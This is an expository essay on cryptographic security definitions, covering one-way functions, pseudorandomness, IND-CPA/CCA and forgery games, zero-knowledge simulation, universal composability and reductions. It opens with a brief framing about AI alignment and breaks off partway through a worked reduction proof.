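# Security against every efficient attacker: cryptographic definitions, reductions and their possible use in AI alignment

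## Why cryptography limits the attacker's computing power

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep information secret or genuine despite attackers. Encryption hides a message from eavesdroppers, and a digital signature shows who sent it. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have usually modelled the attacker as an algorithm, called the adversary, and assumed nothing about it except a limit on its resources. They then try to prove that no algorithm within that limit succeeds. The proofs nearly always assume, without proof, that some well-studied mathematical problem is hard to solve. If that assumption holds, the proofs also cover attacks within the limit that nobody has invented yet.

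AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, has a comparable problem. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and a developer who has tested for every known kind of misbehaviour may still know little about the other kinds a capable system could find. Whether alignment can have guarantees like those in cryptography depends on exactly what those guarantees state and assume.

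*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) describes cryptography before 1982 as consisting of schemes and attacks, where the only reason to trust a scheme was that nobody clever had broken it so far. Running a scheme does not show whether it is secure, because a worthless cipher encrypts and decrypts as smoothly as a good one. *A Brief Introduction to Cryptography* (Kamara, 2017) counts this lack of feedback among the main difficulties of the subject, along with the poor record of designers' intuitions.

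A random number generator can pass a list of statistical tests and still be predictable. One classical generator computes each number from the previous one as x_{i+1} = a·x_i + b mod n. With well-chosen constants, its outputs are evenly mixed, which is what the traditional tests check for. But Blum and Micali (1984) report in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* that Joan Plumstead showed how to infer the rest of the sequence from its earlier members, even when a, b and n are all secret. A designer who wants to rule out the next such discovery needs a claim that covers every attacker with a stated amount of computing power.

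### Perfect secrecy and its price

The first claim of this kind put no limit on the attacker at all. In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, considered an enemy who intercepts the ciphertext (the encrypted message), has unlimited time, and knows everything about the system except which key the two parties drew. Shannon called a system perfectly secret if the ciphertext leaves the enemy's probabilities exactly where they were. For every message m and every ciphertext c,

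Pr[message = m, given ciphertext c] = Pr[message = m].

The one-time pad meets this definition. The parties share a key k of n uniformly random bits, and the sender encrypts an n-bit message m as c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The receiver computes c ⊕ k to recover m. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key encrypts the message to that ciphertext, so every message produces a given ciphertext with the same probability, 2^-n. An attacker who tries every key therefore gets every possible n-bit message exactly once, and learns nothing from the ciphertext about which one was sent.

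Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages. If a ciphertext c can occur, every message must be able to produce c under some key, since otherwise seeing c would rule that message out. A single key decrypts c to a single message, so different messages need different keys. Hiding n-bit messages therefore takes keys of at least n bits. The parties also cannot use an n-bit key for two n-bit messages, because together these amount to a 2n-bit message, which needs a key of at least 2n bits. Shannon thought such systems suitable for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible (a "yes" or "no" needs one bit of key). For anything larger, the parties must first secretly share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined.

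Boaz Barak points out in lecture notes that a few lines of code break every scheme that encrypts a 129-bit message under a 128-bit key. The code tries every key on the ciphertext, which yields at most 2^128 candidate messages. The attacker can then rule out at least half of the 2^129 possible messages, and so learns something about the one that was sent. But trying every key takes an enormous amount of computation. Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* estimates that, at 2018 cloud rates, 2^75 processor cycles would cost about $130 million and 2^99 cycles about $2 quadrillion, roughly the value of all human economic activity to date. Searching through 2^128 keys would cost hundreds of millions of times more than 2^99 cycles.

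Rosulek quotes letters that John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency in 1955, which stayed classified until 2012. Nash observed that a practical key cannot be very long, and that the key is more or less determined once the enemy has intercepted about as many bits as it contains. But the cipher can still be secure in practice if the computation that finds the key takes long enough. Nash also suggested classifying ciphers by how fast that computation grows as the key gets longer.

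Modern definitions of security consider only adversaries that run in a reasonable time, and they tolerate a very small chance that such an adversary succeeds. The second concession is as necessary as the first, because an adversary can guess an n-bit key at random in almost no time and be right with probability 2^-n.

### Polynomial time and negligible probability

"Reasonable" and "very small" have no exact meaning for a cipher of one fixed size. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* explains that if keys never exceed 256 bits, even a search through all of them takes a constant number of steps, which complexity theory classes as fast. Cryptographers therefore define a scheme for all sizes at once. A number n, called the security parameter, sets the size and is often the key length in bits. Running times and probabilities then become functions of n.

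An algorithm is probabilistic polynomial time, or PPT, if it may toss coins and there is a constant c such that it stops within n^c steps for all large enough n. By convention, every algorithm receives the parameter as a string of n ones, written 1^n, because running time is a function of input length. The honest users of a scheme and the adversary must all be PPT, though the adversary's polynomial may be far larger.

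Cryptography defines efficient algorithms as those that run in polynomial time, mainly because polynomials are closed under composition. If a procedure takes n^2 steps and another algorithm calls it n^3 times, the calls take n^5 steps in total, which is still polynomial. A fixed limit of n^3 steps would not have this property, because an algorithm that called an n^3 procedure n times would exceed it. Security proofs constantly build one algorithm out of another, and with polynomials the result remains efficient. The class of polynomial-time algorithms also does not depend on the machine, since ordinary models of computation, from Turing's paper-tape machine to a modern processor, can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers appear to be an exception, since they have polynomial-time algorithms for factoring and some other problems for which nobody knows a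 fast classical method.

Polynomial time is a crude cutoff for efficiency. Rosulek points out that an algorithm taking n^1000 steps counts as efficient and one taking n^(log log log n) steps does not, although the second is faster at any input size anyone will ever use.

The adversary may use randomness partly because guessing is an attack, and a definition that ignored it could count a scheme as secure even if guessing breaks it. Garg (2026), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, adds that random choices sometimes make an algorithm faster. Deterministic adversaries are still covered, since a deterministic algorithm is a PPT algorithm that ignores its coins. Many definitions also give the adversary "advice", a polynomial amount of precomputed information for each value of n.

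The matching notion for probabilities is the negligible function, which eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial. Formally, a function μ is negligible if for every constant c there is an n_0 such that μ(n) < n^-c for all n ≥ n_0.

The function 2^-n is negligible and n^-10 is not, but this is hard to tell from their values at a typical key length. At n = 128, 2^-n is about 3 × 10^-39 and n^-10 is 2^-70, or about 8 × 10^-22, and both are too small to worry about in practice. At n = 16, 2^-n is actually the larger of the two, at about 1.5 × 10^-5 compared with 9 × 10^-13. It becomes the smaller just below n = 59 and stays smaller from there on, and the definition of negligible depends only on how a function behaves for all sufficiently large n.

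How fast the success probability shrinks as n grows matters because an adversary can repeat an attack. If an attack works with probability p and the adversary makes m independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−mp) and at most mp. If p = n^-10, then n^11 attempts, still a polynomial number, raise the chance of success to at least 1 − e^-n. If p = 2^-n, the same number of attempts gives a chance of at most n^11/2^n, which still shrinks towards zero, as it would for any polynomial number of attempts. Probabilities with this property are called negligible.

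An adversary that always wins for n below a million and never wins above it has a negligible success probability, so the definition by itself does not guarantee security at any particular key length. Choosing a key length requires a more exact kind of statement. A function is non-negligible if it exceeds some inverse polynomial for infinitely many n, even if it is tiny in between. Garg's example is a function that equals 2^-n for even n and n^-3 for odd n.

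### Three basic objects

With these terms cryptographers can define the objects from which they build most other things. The simplest is the one-way function, a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Formally, f is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every PPT adversary A,

Pr[f(A(1^n, f(x))) = f(x)] is negligible,

where x is a uniformly random n-bit string. The adversary need not find x itself; any input with the same output will do. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard.

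Pseudorandomness makes randomness depend on the observer. Blum and Micali illustrate this with a bet on a coin that is already spinning in the air. The coin's motion already determines the outcome, but a gambler with a pocket calculator still wins only half the time. A gambler with a camera and a very fast computer might win 51 per cent of the time.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic function G that stretches a random n-bit seed s into a longer string of ℓ(n) bits, such that no efficient test can tell the result from truly random bits. For every PPT distinguisher D, an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1,

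|Pr[D(1^n, G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(1^n, r) = 1]| is negligible,

where r is a uniformly random string of length ℓ(n). Cryptographers call this difference the advantage of D. Rogaway gives an example of a useless generator, one that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros. A distinguisher that checks for 200 zeros has advantage 1 − 2^-200.

The same formula shows that pseudorandomness is possible only against adversaries with limited computing power. A distinguisher with unlimited time can run G on all 2^n seeds and check whether its string is among the results. It always recognises a genuine output, and it mistakes a random string for one with probability at most 2^(n−ℓ(n)), which is no more than 1/2. Its advantage is therefore at least 1/2 against every generator.

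If the attacker's computing power is limited, pseudorandom generators remove the need for a key as long as the message, which made the one-time pad impractical. Two parties who share a short seed s can encrypt a long message m as m ⊕ G(s). By Shannon's theorem, this cannot be perfectly secret, because the seed is shorter than the message. But an efficient eavesdropper who learned anything about m from the ciphertext could also tell G(s) from a truly random pad, which is impossible for an efficient attacker if G is pseudorandom.

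Blum and Micali originally required that no efficient algorithm, given the first bits of a generator's output, could predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. This next-bit test looks weaker than requiring the generator to pass every polynomial-size statistical test, including those nobody has written down. But the two requirements are equivalent, by a theorem they credit to Andrew Yao. The old recipe x_{i+1} = a·x_i + b fails the next-bit test.

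A pseudorandom function extends the idea from strings to functions. A truly random function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings is a table of 2^n independent random entries, and storing it takes n·2^n bits, which for n = 128 is 2^135. A pseudorandom function F replaces the table with an n-bit key k and an efficient rule for computing F_k(x). The tester now receives an oracle, an interface that returns the function's value at any point the tester picks but does not show how it computes that value. The requirement is that for every PPT adversary A,

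|Pr[A^(F_k)(1^n) = 1] − Pr[A^f(1^n) = 1]| is negligible,

where k is a random key, f is a truly random function, and the superscript names the oracle that A may query.

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any pseudorandom generator. Leonid Levin had already shown that such generators exist if and only if some functions remain one-way when applied repeatedly. The paper opens with a boast by Alan Turing, who had written a small program for a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The paper's definition expresses this challenge mathematically, replacing "anyone" with every PPT algorithm.

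### Definition, construction, proof

These ideas came together within a few years, partly because Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted encryption that would let two people play poker over the telephone. Existing public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret can decrypt, relied on functions that are hard to invert without the secret. The journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), explains why this is not enough. A function that is hard to invert on random numbers might be easy to invert on English sentences. It might also reveal part of its input even when the whole input is hard to recover, and in poker even the colour of a card must stay hidden. Richard Lipton had found such a leak, of one bit per card, in an earlier scheme for the game.

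Their answer began by defining encryption as secure if anything an efficient adversary can compute about the message from the ciphertext could also be computed efficiently without it. They described this as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy. They then gave a scheme that encrypts each bit with fresh coin tosses, so the same message has many possible ciphertexts. Finally, they proved that any efficient adversary who learned something about a message from its ciphertext could be turned into an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a number is a square modulo a product of two unknown primes.

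Blum and Micali followed the same order for random bits. Their hard problem was the discrete logarithm, which means finding x from g^x modulo a prime. Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982) proposed a general theory of the information that a feasible computation can extract. Rogaway gives Goldwasser and Micali the pivotal role but adds that no single paper was fully responsible. He estimates that by 2004 about half the papers at the leading cryptography conferences worked this way.

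The theorems that come out of it share a form. There is a problem P and a game G, an experiment with fixed rules in which the adversary attacks the scheme and either wins or loses. The adversary's advantage measures how far it does better than a trivial strategy such as guessing. The theorem then reads:

If every PPT algorithm solves random instances of P with at most negligible probability, then every PPT adversary has at most negligible advantage in G.

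The "if" is there because nobody knows how to prove the theorem without it. Proving that one of these problems is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions which are easy to check but hard to find), and that question remains open. In Goldwasser and Micali's paper, proving a task hard therefore means proving it equivalent to a problem that has resisted mathematicians for a long time. Kamara therefore warns against the usual name for the method, "provable security", and mentions "reductionist security" as an alternative. The proof establishes security relative to one definition, one class of adversaries and one assumption. Within those limits, the second "every" in the theorem covers any PPT adversary, whatever method it uses and whether or not anyone has thought of it.

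## Security games: what the attacker sees, may ask and must achieve

A theorem about every efficient adversary needs an exact definition of a successful attack. In *Definitions!*, Albrecht shows that bad ciphers can satisfy plausible definitions of security. If the definition requires that an attacker who sees the ciphertext cannot learn the key, a cipher that ignores its key and outputs the message unchanged satisfies it. If the attacker must not learn the message, a cipher can still scramble the first half and leave the second half readable. Even requiring that the attacker learn nothing about the message except its length is not enough when there are two messages. If Alice encrypts her answers to two questions and the ciphertexts are identical, an eavesdropper knows that she gave the same answer twice.

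Cryptographers therefore write a definition as a game between the adversary and a challenger, an algorithm that plays the part of the honest users. *An introduction to provable security* (Stebila, 2014) has the challenger generate the keys, run the adversary and answer its queries, and decide at the end whether the adversary has won. The definition specifies what the adversary may see and ask, how much computing it may do, and what it must achieve. Within these limits, the adversary may choose its queries and use the replies in any way.

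### Guessing which of two messages

The basic game for encryption has the name indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. For a public-key scheme it runs as follows.

1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m_0 and m_1.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, encrypts m_b, and hands over the ciphertext c.
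4. The adversary outputs a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

An adversary that ignores c and tosses its own coin wins half the time, so the definition measures the distance from one half:

Adv(A) = |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|.

The scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every PPT adversary. The advantage is at most 1/2, though some authors double the formula so that a perfect attack scores 1. The formula takes an absolute value because reversing the answers of an adversary that is nearly always wrong gives one that is nearly always right.

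"Chosen plaintext" means that the adversary can obtain encryptions of any messages it likes. With a public key, it can compute them itself. When the honest parties share a secret key instead, it cannot, so the challenger provides an encryption oracle. In Albrecht's version, the adversary may submit many pairs of messages, and the oracle always encrypts the left one or always the right one, depending on b. The messages in a pair must have equal length because ciphertexts usually reveal length, and the adversary could otherwise use it to tell which message was encrypted.

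The game lets the adversary choose the messages. Real eavesdroppers seldom can, but they often know a good deal about what they are intercepting. Villar (2025) points out in *Security Models Notes* that the game covers an attacker who knows everything about the message except a single bit. Letting the adversary choose also means that the definition needs no assumption about what people send.

An adversary can always win this game against a deterministic encryption scheme, which always encrypts a given message under a given key to the same ciphertext. The adversary picks two different messages, receives c, obtains the encryption of m_0, and compares it with c. It answers 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. Different messages must have different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decrypt them, so the adversary is always right and its advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

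RSA, the public-key system of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is deterministic in its basic form. It encrypts m as m^e mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes and both n and e are public. In a toy example with n = 33 and e = 3, the adversary chooses the messages 2 and 5. If the challenge is 26, the adversary computes 2^3 = 8, which does not match, and answers that the message was 5. (5^3 = 125, which leaves remainder 26 when divided by 33.) The attack works just as well when n has thousands of digits, because it does not require factoring n or recovering the secret key.

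Making encryption random prevents this attack. In the Goldwasser-Micali scheme, the public key contains n and a number y that is not a square modulo n, though nobody can easily tell this without the factors of n. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x^2 mod n for 0 or y·x^2 mod n for 1. An adversary who encrypts the same bit again will almost certainly get a different number, since about n/4 ciphertexts stand for each bit. Comparing ciphertexts therefore no longer helps the adversary, but ruling out other strategies requires a proof.

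### Adding a decryption oracle

Besides listening, an attacker on a network can send ciphertexts of its own making and watch how the receiver reacts. An error message or a reply may reveal something about the decrypted message. The game called indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack, or IND-CCA, models these reactions by giving the adversary a decryption oracle. The adversary submits any ciphertext and gets back the decrypted message or a notice that the ciphertext is invalid. Few real receivers reveal this much, but the oracle covers every reaction that depends only on the decrypted message, because an adversary who has the message can work out the reaction for itself.

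The oracle must refuse one query, the challenge ciphertext c, because otherwise the adversary could have c decrypted and win against any scheme. In a weaker version of the game, CCA1, the adversary can use the oracle only before it receives c. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, in which the attacker can use someone's decryption machine for a while but never gets the key. In CCA2 the oracle stays available afterwards, so the adversary can make queries that depend on c. Villar describes CCA2 as today's standard for general-purpose public-key encryption.

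Goldwasser and Micali's scheme loses the CCA2 game. Let the two messages be the bits 0 and 1. The adversary receives c, multiplies it by the public number y, and asks the oracle to decrypt the result. If c was x^2, then c·y = y·x^2, which is an encryption of 1. If c was y·x^2, then c·y = (y·x)^2, which is an encryption of 0. Since c·y differs from c, the oracle has to decrypt it. The answer is always the opposite of the hidden bit, so the adversary wins every time. A scheme can therefore hide its messages well from an eavesdropper and still fail completely against someone who can alter a ciphertext and learn how the altered version decrypts.

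According to Stebila, the best definition generally gives the attacker the easiest goal and the strongest powers, because a scheme that meets it also survives every weaker attack. However, such a definition may protect against attackers who do not exist and make the scheme slower or more complicated. Rogaway discusses this problem in the usual definition for block ciphers, which scramble blocks of fixed length under a key. The definition lets the adversary ask for the encryption of any block, although most real uses of a block cipher give an attacker far less freedom. Rogaway defends it on the grounds that AES, the most widely used block cipher, seems to satisfy it, and that it is strong enough to support simple constructions. Weaker and more natural definitions have not proved useful for designing anything. For basic components, Rogaway prefers a simple, pessimistic definition to one that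 models real attackers more faithfully but is more complicated.

### Forging a signature on anything new

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key attach a string to a message, and anyone can check that string with the matching public key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called such schemes "secure" without saying against what kind of attack, and that it was therefore no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke them.

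One of their examples is a scheme by Michael Rabin in which the signature on a message M is a square root of M modulo n = p·q. Only someone who knows the primes p and q can find such roots. If the attacker sees only signatures on messages that others chose, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n. But an attacker who can choose a message to be signed can get the secret key with probability 1/2 from a single query. It picks a random x and asks the signer to sign x^2 mod n. The signer returns a square root y. A square modulo n has four square roots, and the signer does not know which one the attacker started from, so half the time y is neither x nor −x modulo n. Then n divides x^2 − y^2 = (x + y)(x − y) but divides neither factor, so the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes.

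Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the adversary the strongest access for which they could find a natural example. It receives the public key and a signing oracle, and each message it submits may depend on all the signatures it has already received. They mention a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document a client brings in. Finally, the adversary outputs a message m and a string σ. The adversary wins if σ passes the public check as a signature on m and it never asked the oracle to sign m. Its advantage is its probability of winning, with no 1/2 subtracted, because guessing a signature hardly ever works.

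The paper ranks four ways of breaking a scheme, from worst to mildest:

- In a total break, the attacker computes the secret key.
- In a universal forgery, it finds some efficient method of signing any message, with or without the key.
- In a selective forgery, it signs one particular message that it chose in advance.
- In an existential forgery, it signs at least one new message, over whose content it may have no control.

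The game counts an existential forgery as a win, even if the forged message is gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that such a forgery might be only a minor nuisance, but a scheme that resists existential forgery also resists the three worse kinds. A definition that counted only meaningful messages would also have to specify which messages are meaningful, and that depends on the application. A random-looking string may be nonsense in a letter but usable as a cryptographic key. Because the game counts a forgery of any message, the guarantee holds whatever messages users decide to sign.

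Meaningless forgeries can also lead to meaningful ones. In the basic RSA signature scheme, a signature on m is a number σ with σ^e = m mod n. Anyone can choose σ first and then compute the message it signs. With n = 33 and e = 3, choosing σ = 7 gives 7^3 = 343, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 33, so 7 is a valid signature on 13. The attacker did not choose 13 and may have no use for it. But suppose the attacker wants a signature on 2, which the signer refuses to sign. It instead asks for a signature on 2 × 13 = 26, which looks harmless, and receives 5. Dividing 5 by 7 modulo 33 gives 29, and 29^3 = 2 mod 33, so 29 is a valid signature on 2. This works because the product of two RSA signatures is a signature on the product of the messages.

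Presenting a message again with the signature that the signer gave it does not count as forgery. If repeating an old signed order could do damage, the system needs further protection, such as a date or serial number inside the message.

### Whether the guessing game captures secrecy

The forgery game is close to what users of signatures fear. The encryption game, in which the attacker tries to tell which of two messages was encrypted, is less obviously connected to what users want. They want something closer to semantic security, Goldwasser and Micali's requirement that the ciphertext should not help an efficient adversary compute anything about the message.

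Goldwasser and Micali made this exact by comparing two situations. In both, someone draws a message m at random from a known distribution, and the adversary must guess f(m), where f is some property of the message, such as its first word or whether it mentions money. In the first situation, the adversary gets no ciphertext, so its best strategy is to guess the most likely value, which is right with some probability p. In the second, it gets an encryption of m and may even choose f after seeing the public key. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary who has the ciphertext is right with probability noticeably above p. For instance, if nine messages in ten are "no" and the rest are "yes", an adversary without the ciphertext can be right 90 per cent of the time by always guessing "no", and under a semantically secure scheme the ciphertext does not let any efficient adversary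 do noticeably better.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme has this property if no efficient algorithm can find two messages whose encryptions another efficient algorithm can tell apart, which is essentially the guessing game above. Suppose an adversary, given an encryption of m, guesses f(m) with probability p + ε. If it is instead given an encryption of some fixed, unrelated message m*, its output no longer depends on m, so it agrees with f(m) with probability at most p. The adversary therefore behaves differently on encryptions of m* and of a typical m, and this difference can be used to tell the two messages apart. Because f may be impossible to compute, Goldwasser and Micali detect the difference by running the adversary many times on encryptions of both messages and looking for an output that comes up noticeably more often for one of them.

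The converse is easier to prove. If an adversary can tell encryptions of m_0 and m_1 apart, let the message m be one of these two with equal probability, and let f(m) = m. Then p = 1/2, and the adversary can guess f(m) with probability greater than 1/2.

Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared these two definitions with a very different one by Yao and showed that all three are essentially equivalent. When people start from different descriptions of an informal idea such as secrecy and arrive at the same set of schemes, that is good evidence that their definitions match the idea, though no theorem can prove it. The equivalence also lets one explain to users what semantic security promises and then do the proofs with the guessing game, which is far easier to handle. However, all these definitions give the adversary the same view of the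 system, so their agreement is not evidence that the view is complete.

### Simulation and zero knowledge

Semantic security compares an adversary who has the ciphertext with one who does not. Simulation, the second style of definition, extends this comparison to whole conversations. If someone could have produced a convincing copy of the conversation without taking part in it, they learned nothing by taking part.

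This idea comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They observed that a proof usually conveys more than the truth of the theorem, and defined zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey only that the theorem is true. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that q is a square modulo n, where n is again a product of two secret primes. The prover knows a number w with w^2 = q mod n and could send it, but then the verifier would know w too. They can do the following instead.

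1. The prover picks a random r and sends a = r^2 mod n.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. On 0, the prover sends z = r. On 1, it sends z = r·w mod n.
4. The verifier checks that z^2 = a mod n if the coin was 0, and that z^2 = a·q mod n if it was 1.

If q is not a square, a and a·q cannot both be squares. A cheating prover can therefore answer at most one of the two challenges, so the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/2 in each round. After 40 rounds, the chance that it escapes detection is at most 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

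The proof that the verifier learns nothing else uses a simulator, an efficient algorithm that does not know w but produces conversations that look just like the real ones. The simulator guesses the coin value in advance. If it guesses 0, it picks a random z and sets a = z^2 mod n. If it guesses 1, it picks a random z and sets a = z^2/q mod n. Either way a is a random square, as in a real conversation, so it reveals nothing about the guess. If the verifier then sends the guessed value, the simulator replies with z and the check succeeds. If not, the simulator resets the verifier to an earlier state, which it can do because the verifier is an algorithm, and tries again. It needs two attempts on average. This works even for dishonest verifiers, however they choose the coin value. Therefore, whatever a verifier could compute after talking to the prover, it could also have computed by running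 the simulator.

A conversation with a real prover can be convincing even though anyone can fake a transcript of one, because the prover has to send a before it receives the challenge and gets no second try. The simulator succeeds only because it can fix a and z together and discard the attempts that go wrong.

The technique applies beyond squares. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

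### Protocols that run side by side

Cryptographers can also use simulation to define security for tasks such as auctions and elections, where several parties have secrets and do not trust one another. In an ideal world, all parties would hand their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who would compute the results and give each party its own result. An actual protocol, which has no trusted party, is secure if for every adversary attacking it there is a simulator in the ideal world that achieves the same effect. The adversary can then do no more harm than it could in the ideal world, so cryptographers do not need to list everything that could go wrong.

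This guarantee holds for a protocol that runs alone, but can fail when two copies run at once. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* describes a zero-knowledge proof with an added stage, based on puzzles that the prover can solve and the verifier cannot. The prover sends the verifier a puzzle, and the verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own. If the attempt is correct, the prover reveals its secret. Otherwise, it solves the verifier's puzzle. This is harmless in a single run because the verifier can't solve the prover's puzzle. But a verifier with two runs open can take the prover's puzzle from the first run and submit it as its own in the second. The prover solves it, the verifier sends that solution back in the first run, and the prover reveals the secret.

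Sealed bids can go wrong in a similar way. In a common method, a bidder publishes c = g^x·h^r, where x is the bid, r is a random number, and g and h are public elements of a suitable group. This value hides x, and the bidder cannot later reveal a different bid. But a rival who doesn't know x can publish c·g, which is a valid sealed bid of x + 1. When the first bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r, and wins the auction by one unit. The method still met its definition, because the first bid stayed secret until the bidder revealed it and neither bidder changed a bid after publishing it.

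Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, strengthened the definition so that security survives such combinations. The framework adds an algorithm called the environment, which stands for everything outside the protocol: the users, other protocols, and attacks on them. The environment supplies the parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and exchanges messages with the adversary at any moment while the protocol is running. Finally it outputs one bit, its guess as to whether it has been watching the real protocol or the ideal world. A protocol π securely realises an ideal process φ if for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient environment E,

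|Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with φ and S]| is negligible.

In earlier definitions, the environment could communicate with the adversary only before the protocol started and after it finished. Allowing communication during the protocol rules out the trick from the zero-knowledge example, because the simulator must now keep responding to the environment and cannot reset it to an earlier state when a guess goes wrong.

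Canetti's composition theorem makes up for this difficulty by letting designers analyse each part of a system by itself. Suppose engineers design a large system ρ as if it could call on the trusted party φ, then replace each call with a run of π. The theorem guarantees that the resulting system securely realises the original one, so no environment can tell them apart, even when any number of copies run at once alongside protocols that nobody had thought of when π was designed.

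For encryption and signatures, the new definition adds little to the earlier ones. Canetti reports that realising ideal public-key encryption is essentially equivalent to security under chosen-ciphertext attack (if the adversary decides in advance which parties to corrupt), and that realising ideal signatures is essentially equivalent to the attacker being unable to win a forgery game of the kind described above. But two parties who have only an authenticated channel cannot carry out sealed commitments, coin tossing or zero-knowledge proofs to this standard. They need some trusted help at the start, such as a random string that both know nobody has tampered with, or an authority that registers keys. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, gave general constructions that use such a shared string. If most of the participants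 are honest, protocols can work without one.

Rogaway called general frameworks of this kind probably the most important work on definitions then under way, but he had doubts about them. They are long and hard to follow, and a definition that few people can read is not much use. A simulator expresses a clear intuition in zero knowledge, but its role in key exchange seems mostly technical. The description of an ideal process may also leave out something that matters. For example, voters should be unable to prove to anyone how they voted, because otherwise others could buy or coerce their votes. Rogaway was not sure that describing an ideal voting protocol would capture this requirement.

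### Definitions without proofs

Rogaway also argues that a definition is worth having even if nobody has proved anything about it. The best example is authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and shows that nobody has altered it. Practitioners had wanted both properties for decades, and each had its own definition. There are several ways to combine encryption with authentication, and some do not work, although most people assumed that simply doing both was enough. Until about 2000 nobody had defined what the two should achieve together, so nobody could say exactly which combinations failed.

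Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency published an efficient scheme for authenticated encryption called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke it right away. Rogaway's explanation is that they knew the definition, which specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as a win, so they knew what to look for. He adds that the first person to define a complicated goal usually breaks all the existing protocols for it without much effort. Rogaway has spent a career on definitions and may favour this explanation for that reason, and a single case cannot separate the effect of the definition from the skill of the attackers. But two quick breaks of a scheme from such an experienced agency suggest that its designers lacked something other than talent.

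Definitions can also contain mistakes. In 1995 Bellare and Rogaway defined security for protocols that give two parties a fresh shared key. The adversary receives either the real key or a random one and must tell which, and the definition required this test to be the adversary's last query. Charles Rackoff then found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some applications that then used the key. Dropping the restriction fixed the problem. Rogaway expects most first attempts at a complicated definition to contain errors of this sort, but thinks such errors do not greatly reduce the value of a good definition. He guessed that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they had done for cryptography, though he admitted he had no particular evidence.

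## Reductions: how one proof covers every efficient attacker

A security game allows infinitely many adversaries, so nobody can check them one at a time. Cryptographers instead want to prove that if a problem P is hard, no efficient adversary wins the game. They do this by proving the contrapositive, that if some efficient adversary A wins, then some efficient algorithm B solves P. The proof is called a reduction, and in it they write out B in full except for one subroutine, which is A.

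The proof relies only on A's probability of winning and its running time, not on how A works. If somebody later invents a new kind of attack, B will turn it into a method for solving P.

Stebila gives an example with hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short string. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash, and a good hash function makes collisions hard to find. The Merkle-Damgård construction builds a hash function H from a simpler function h that accepts only inputs of a fixed size. It cuts the message into blocks m_1, m_2 and so on, starts from a fixed value v_0, and computes v_i = h(m_i, v_{i-1}) for each block in turn. The last block also contains the length of the message, and the last v_i is the hash.

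Suppose A finds a collision in H. B compares the two computations, starting from the end. The final outputs of h are equal. If the inputs that produced them differ, B has found a collision in h. If the inputs are the same, the two messages have the same length and the previous outputs of h were also equal, so B moves back one block and compares again. B must eventually find a difference, because otherwise the messages would be identical. B therefore succeeds whenever A does, so if nobody can find collisions in h, nobody can find them in H.

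The widely used hash function MD5 has this structure. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and coauthors presented two colliding inputs, and by 2014 the best attack took only about 2^18 operations. As Stebila points out, the theorem remained true. B converts every MD5 collision into a collision in the inner function h, so the attacks showed that the assumption about h was false.

### A complete proof for an encryption scheme

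Most reductions also have to deal with an adversary that asks questions and wins only some of the time. Kamara works through such a proof for a simple secret-key scheme. Two parties share an n-bit key k for a pseudorandom function F. To encrypt an n-bit message m, the sender picks a random n-bit string r and sends

(r, F_k(r) ⊕ m).

The receiver knows k, computes F_k(r), and adds it to the second part to recover m. The sender transmits r unencrypted. Each message's r determines a fresh pad, which an eavesdropper without the key should be unable to compute.

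In the chosen-plaintext game, A may ask for the encryption of q messages, some before and some after it submits its two challenge messages m_0 and m_1. The hard problem is to tell F_k from a truly random function f. So B has access to an oracle g, which is either F_k for a random key or f, and has to work out which. B plays the part of the challenger:

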